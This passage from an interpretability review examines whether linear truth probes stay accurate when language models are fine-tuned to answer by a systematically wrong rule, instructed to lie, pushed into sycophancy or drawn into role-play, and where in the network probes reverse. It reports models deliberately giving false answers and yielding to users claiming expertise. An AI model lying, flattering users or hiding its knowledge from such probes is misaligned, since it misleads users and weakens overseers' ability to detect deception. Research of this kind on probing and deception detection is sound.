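Training on task sequences also made the context signal more uniform, although the training didn't target this. The parallelism score rose from 0.481 to 0.638 and CCGP from 0.591 to 0.666, with most of the increase in the middle and higher layers. But learning the task could have improved the behaviour and the internal states separately, so this experiment doesn't show that one caused the other.

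GeoStruct is the better test of cause because it acts on the states directly. Applying it to the higher layers raised accuracy on the first inference trial by 21 percentage points, and applying it to the middle layers raised accuracy by 17 points. The gain for the lower layers was only 5 points and not significant. These results only partly match the differences in the context signal between sessions with and without inference. The signal differed clearly in the higher layers, but probe accuracy hardly differed in the middle layers.

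GeoStruct gave the models information about the right answers as well as an arrangement, because the researchers grouped the states using the correct context, response and reward for every trial. Making the left–right difference parallel across contexts could help a model choose the correct response even if the context signal stayed the same. Training with only the context part of GeoStruct would show whether the context signal is responsible for the effect, and training with shuffled labels would show how much effect any change to the weights can have.

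Activation patching would be a more direct test, since it needs no training. On the first inference trial, a researcher could replace the model's state at the end of the previous line with the state from the same position in a session that has the same words but the other context. If the model uses that state to determine the context, its answer should reverse whichever word comes next. If the answer stays the same, the model may be looking up the context in the earlier lines instead.

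All of these experiments with language models used invented words, so the models could learn the usual answer only from earlier trials in the same session. After a few changes, both contexts were also about equally familiar. The results therefore concern how a model chooses between two recently learned mappings. They don't show whether a model can set aside an answer learned in pretraining.

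## Worked case: models fine-tuned to answer by two rules

In the Alice and Bob models of Mallen and colleagues, one of the rules does contradict what a model learned in pretraining. The researchers fine-tuned eight base models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each of 12 datasets of two-answer questions, which made 96 models. Each model learned both rules in the same round of training. Alice's rule always gives the correct answer, while Bob's systematic error depends on the dataset, as these four examples show:

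| Dataset | Alice's rule | Bob's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | Is the sum correct? | Is it the correct sum with the first digit raised by one? |
| Hemisphere | Is the city in the Northern hemisphere? | Is the city's longitude greater than zero? |
| Authors | Did this person write the book? | Does this person have the author's first name? |
| Inference | Does one sentence contradict the other? | Does the second sentence contain a word like "not" or "never"? |

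In the addition dataset, each prompt gives a sum and then a name, as in "24 + 31 = 65. Bob:", and the model answers "True" or "False".

| Sum | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| 24 + 31 = 55 | true | false |
| 24 + 31 = 65 | false | true |
| 24 + 31 = 58 | false | false |

No sum is true under both rules, so all the congruent items have the label "false".

### Applying Alice's probe to Bob's prompts

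Mallen and colleagues ran the cross-rule test from Alice's prompts to Bob's at every layer. On questions where the two rules disagree, an AUROC of 1 means the probe follows the correct answer, and 0 means it follows Bob's.

They then reported the earliest layer at which the probe's lead over guessing, on Alice's prompts, was at least 95% of the best layer's lead. If the best layer had an AUROC of 0.90, for example, any layer with at least 0.88 would qualify. This calculation doesn't use Bob's prompts, but they adopted it partly because they had seen that middle layers transferred better than late ones, so it isn't completely independent of the result.

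At the chosen layers, the probes mostly kept giving the correct answer while the model gave Bob's. In later layers the probes transferred less predictably, and some followed the model's output instead.

To compare methods, Mallen and colleagues calculated how much of the gap between untruthful and truthful contexts a probe recovers:

share recovered = (probe's AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

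The ceiling is the AUROC of a probe trained on the correct answers to Alice's prompts, and the floor is the AUROC of a probe trained on Bob's answers to his own prompts. The ceiling averaged 0.89 and the floor 0.53, so recovering 89% of the gap means an AUROC of about 0.85. In a harder version, the researchers trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's.

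| Probe | Share recovered | Share recovered, easy to hard |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, both answers | 89% | 75% |
| Difference of means, both answers | 85% | 72% |
| Logistic regression, end of prompt | 81% | 68% |
| Difference of means, end of prompt | 76% | 69% |

The "both answers" probes read the state after each possible answer and join the two vectors. A difference-of-means probe uses the direction from the average state for one label to the average state for the other.

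These percentages seem to include questions on which Alice and Bob agree, because the floor would otherwise be close to 0. They therefore test persistence less directly than the scores on disagreements alone. But when the researchers trained a probe with the correct labels on Bob's own prompts, it recovered about 98% of the gap on hard questions, so almost all the information was present.

The result also didn't depend much on how many weights the researchers trained. They had trained only a small set of added weights. When they trained all the weights instead, the best probe's share on the harder test fell from 76% to 69% (excluding the largest model).

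### Random probes and datasets where the measure fails

A probe can do well with random weights if the researcher chooses its sign. Mallen and colleagues drew ten million random directions, reversed any that scored below 0.5 on Alice's easy questions, and tested them on Bob's hard ones. Random probes that separated the answers reasonably well were "somewhat common". Some followed the correct answer under both names, and others followed the model's output. The fair baseline for a trained probe is therefore the spread of random scores, which is stricter than 0.5.

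The share recovered becomes meaningless when the floor and ceiling are close together. On hard questions about capitals, the floor was 0.89 and the ceiling was 0.93, so a probe with an AUROC of 0.85 would recover −100% of the gap. On hard questions about authors, both were 0.64 after rounding, and the reported shares ranged from about −2,400% to 538%. The researchers found that the models had trouble learning Bob's errors on these two datasets. They averaged the AUROCs across datasets before calculating the overall shares, which keeps such extreme values from dominating the results.

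The authors dataset fails in another way. Anyone who wrote the book also has the author's first name, so whenever the rules disagree, the correct answer is "no" and Bob's is "yes". An AUROC needs examples of both labels, so Mallen and colleagues had to leave this dataset out of the test on disagreements.

### The same test in a recurrent model

Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, repeated the experiment with Mamba, a recurrent model without attention. They fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba model and a transformer of similar size on 11 of these tasks.

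Their results for single datasets can be used to check whether the model's answers had changed. All figures below are AUROCs on hard questions, apparently measured against the correct answers. The probe is a difference-of-means probe trained on Alice's easy questions.

| Dataset | Mamba's answers, Alice | Mamba's answers, Bob | Probe on Bob's prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | 0.87 | 0.21 | 0.82 |
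| Addition | 0.81 | 0.31 | 0.73 |
| Subtraction | 0.91 | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| Squaring | 0.77 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Capitals | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.84 |

The first three rows are the best evidence for persistence, because the model's answers clearly reversed and the probe still favoured the correct ones. The high probe score for capitals is little evidence of it, since Mamba's answers were just as accurate under Bob's name. For squaring, the probe scored close to chance.

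Across all 11 datasets, this kind of probe averaged 0.78 for Mamba and 0.75 for the transformer. The main results table lists 0.52 for the transformer with logistic regression on both answers, but this seems to be a copying error, because the paper's figures for the separate datasets average 0.71 and 0.52 is the figure for squaring.

### Which label persists?

A probe is anchored to the item if it gives the same output for that item whichever rule is active. In the test from Alice to Bob, the label that persisted was the correct answer. Pretraining also favours that answer, since representing whether 24 + 31 is 55 would help a model predict the large amount of arithmetic in its training text. The result therefore doesn't show that a model would retain whatever label it learned first.

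In the reverse test, Mallen and colleagues trained probes on Bob's answers to his own prompts and applied them to Alice's prompts. Before the experiments, they had considered the "Chameleon" hypothesis, that the model represents only the truth (or some typical set of beliefs) in every context and adjusts its output to fit the character. If so, Bob's answers should be hard to find in Alice's prompts. But these probes didn't follow the model's output either, even though the output was now correct. They conclude that what each character would answer remains readable when the other is speaking, which would mean that an incorrect label can persist too.

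Even so, Bob's labels depend on properties of the items themselves. A model could represent whether a city lies east of Greenwich, or whether a sentence contains "not", without having learned anything about Bob. The arithmetic errors are less natural, but the item still determines them. Training the same probes on the original models, before fine-tuning, would show how much of Bob's rule was readable from the start.

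The models learned both rules together during fine-tuning, so neither came first. To test whether a first-learned label persists, a researcher could teach a model arbitrary labels for invented words, reverse them in a second round of training, and then look for the original labels. Mallen and colleagues doubt that a model could hold every character's answers in every context, because its internal states have limited room.

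They also changed the states, reflecting each one across the plane at right angles to the probe's direction:

h′ = h − 2⟨h − μ, w⟩w,

where μ is the average state and w is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1. Reflections along difference-of-means directions changed the answers much more than reflections along logistic-regression directions. But the effect was relatively small in the middle layers, where these probes transferred best. The persistent signal may have little influence on the answer there, although the researchers suggest that the altered states might simply have disrupted later layers.

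### Telling a model to lie

Fine-tuning isn't necessary to produce false answers. Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, gave models factual statements to judge "True" or "False" under a truthful, a neutral or a deceptive instruction. They report that all the models readily reversed their answers, but the share of correct answers to simple positive statements varies too much for that:

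| Model | Truthful instruction | Deceptive instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97% | 10% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 98% | 16% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 99% | 60% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 97% | 79% |
| Mistral 7B | 96% | 92% |

In Llama 8B and Gemma 9B, probes predicted the instructed answer under all three instructions, most accurately in the middle to later layers. Long and colleagues infer that the factual signal remains when the model is instructed to lie. But they trained new probes for each instruction. After a full reversal, such a probe can be a truth probe with its sign changed, so these scores can't show whether the original direction kept its sign.

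In Jayabahu's game, a model tells allies a secret bit and tells rivals the opposite. Jayabahu trained probes on ally trials and applied them unchanged to rival trials. In two models that were only instructed to lie, these probes identified the true bit perfectly at some earlier layers, but their predictions were reversed at the final layer, with AUROCs of 0.015 and 0.019. This resembles the difference between middle and late layers in the Alice and Bob models.

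At least one direction that had worked on ally trials kept its sign on rival trials, even at the final layer. Jayabahu retrained probes for each wording of the instruction to Llama 8B, and some of them reversed, but the fixed probe's final-layer AUROC on rival trials stayed between 0.875 and 1.000 across 14 wordings.

Models sometimes fail to lie when told to, and these failures help separate the instruction from the answer. *Representations in Motion* (2026) compares honest answers, successful lies and failed lies about the same statements. Failed lies resembled successful lies along the direction that separated the honest and lying conditions, but resembled honest answers along the direction that separated successful from failed lies. The model's internal states therefore reflected the instruction even when the model didn't follow it, though a probe could also be detecting the instruction's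 wording. Along the direction from true to false, failed lies matched neither honest answers nor successful lies.

### When only the question changes

A probe can lose accuracy without any lie or change of rule. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on plain statements such as "The city of Paris is in France," then added "Is the following correct?" before the statements. For simple facts, the best directions with and without the question were almost at right angles in many layers, and the original probes' accuracy fell sharply in some of those layers. Experiments on lying need a comparison of this kind because a probe that fails after "answer incorrectly" might have failed after any new instruction.

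In layers 4 to 10 of Llama 3.1 8B, probes trained on statements without "not" almost always scored false statements above true ones when tested on statements with "not" (AUROC near 0). By the middle layers, the probes transferred well. Perhaps the early layers mainly represent whether the city and the country belong together. "Paris is not in Australia" is true because Paris and Australia don't belong together, so a probe that detects belonging together would label it false.

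If that is right, the early signal is a property of the item, and the truth of the whole statement comes later, much as role came before answer in Li and Webb's small networks. In Jayabahu's game, truth comes first and the instructed answer later. The depth of a truth direction therefore depends on which signals the model has to compute from which others.

### Role-play and long conversations

Lampinen and colleagues retrained the probe to recognise true answers even on "opposite day", then tested it after several longer conversations. These included the one about the model's own consciousness and one in which the model described the spiritual power of chakras and ended up calling itself a god. Most of the experiments used scripts that the tested model had not written, but a conversation with the model itself gave similar results. The table shows how often Gemma 3 27B answered correctly.

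| Questions | No conversation | After consciousness conversation | After chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | 0% |

As with the questions about consciousness, the probe's scores reversed on questions about chakras and mostly kept their sign on general facts. Lampinen and colleagues take this as evidence that generic information is preserved. But the model still answered the general questions correctly, so they are congruent items, and a probe that tracked either the truth or the model's answer would classify them correctly. Only questions on which the model's answer changed can show whether the information persists, and on those the probe's scores reversed. The chakra questions are better evidence than the consciousness questions, because the correct answers about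 a model's consciousness are open to dispute.

The change also reversed quickly. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, the probe's scores swung back and forth as the speaker changed. After the chakras conversation, a single exchange in which the model criticised its earlier replies moved the scores much of the way back. Science-fiction stories that the model had apparently written on request had much less effect, even when they were about a conscious language model. Lampinen and colleagues therefore think that the states change with the role the model is playing, and that its knowledge stays the same.

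Ying and colleagues trained a probe on statements that followed an instruction to pretend to be dishonest, and it had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary statements. The score is low mainly because the researchers count true statements as lies after that instruction, since the user has asked for false ones. Scored by truth alone, the AUROC is about 0.72, so the probe mostly ranked true and false statements in the same order in both settings, and this isn't another reversal. A probe trained on ordinary statements and tested after the instruction scored about 0.55, or 0.45 by truth, which is close to guessing. The probe that they trained on all their datasets had to rank true statements higher in ordinary text and lower after this instruction, so it must have at least partly followed what the user expected, rather than truth alone.

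They also studied sycophancy, in which a model gives up its own answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. Probes trained on ordinary truths had an AUROC of 0.74 for these false answers in the base version of Llama 70B and 0.62 in the chat version. The signal weakened but did not reverse, and training the model as an assistant seems to have weakened it further.

### Why some probes reverse

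Layer depth explains some of the disagreement between these results. The correct answer persisted in the middle layers of the Alice and Bob models, and Jayabahu's probes reversed only in later layers. But in Gemma, the reversal after a conversation appeared about a third of the way through the network, as soon as the probe could reliably identify true answers, and continued through the later layers.

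Where the probes read the model's state can't explain the difference either. Lampinen and colleagues read it at the answer, the word "yes" or "no" in the prompt. The most successful probes in the Alice and Bob experiments also read it at the answer.

Persistence has no simple relationship to model size. Mallen and colleagues' probes recovered more of the gap in more capable models, which suggests stronger persistence. In the Gemma family, however, the 27- and 12-billion-parameter models showed clear reversals after a conversation, while the 4-billion-parameter model hardly changed, though it may just have been worse at using the conversation.

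A more likely explanation is that the two kinds of rule change require the model to do different things. When Bob's name appears, the model has to make a narrow error on one type of question, and it can compute the correct answer and then change it. A long role-play conversation gives the model a character for whom the false answer is the right one. Opposite day falls between these cases because the instruction mentions the "real answer" that the model has to reverse. The retrained probe kept its sign on opposite day but not after the role-play.

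No experiment has compared these rule changes in one model with the same questions. A researcher could fine-tune a copy of a model on Bob's addition errors, instruct the original to make the same errors, and separately lead the original into them through a conversation with a character who believes the wrong answers. The researcher could then apply probes trained on the original model's ordinary answers to all three settings without retraining them. Scoring only the sums on which the model's answer had changed would prevent a half-learned rule from being mistaken for a sign that the model still represents the truth.
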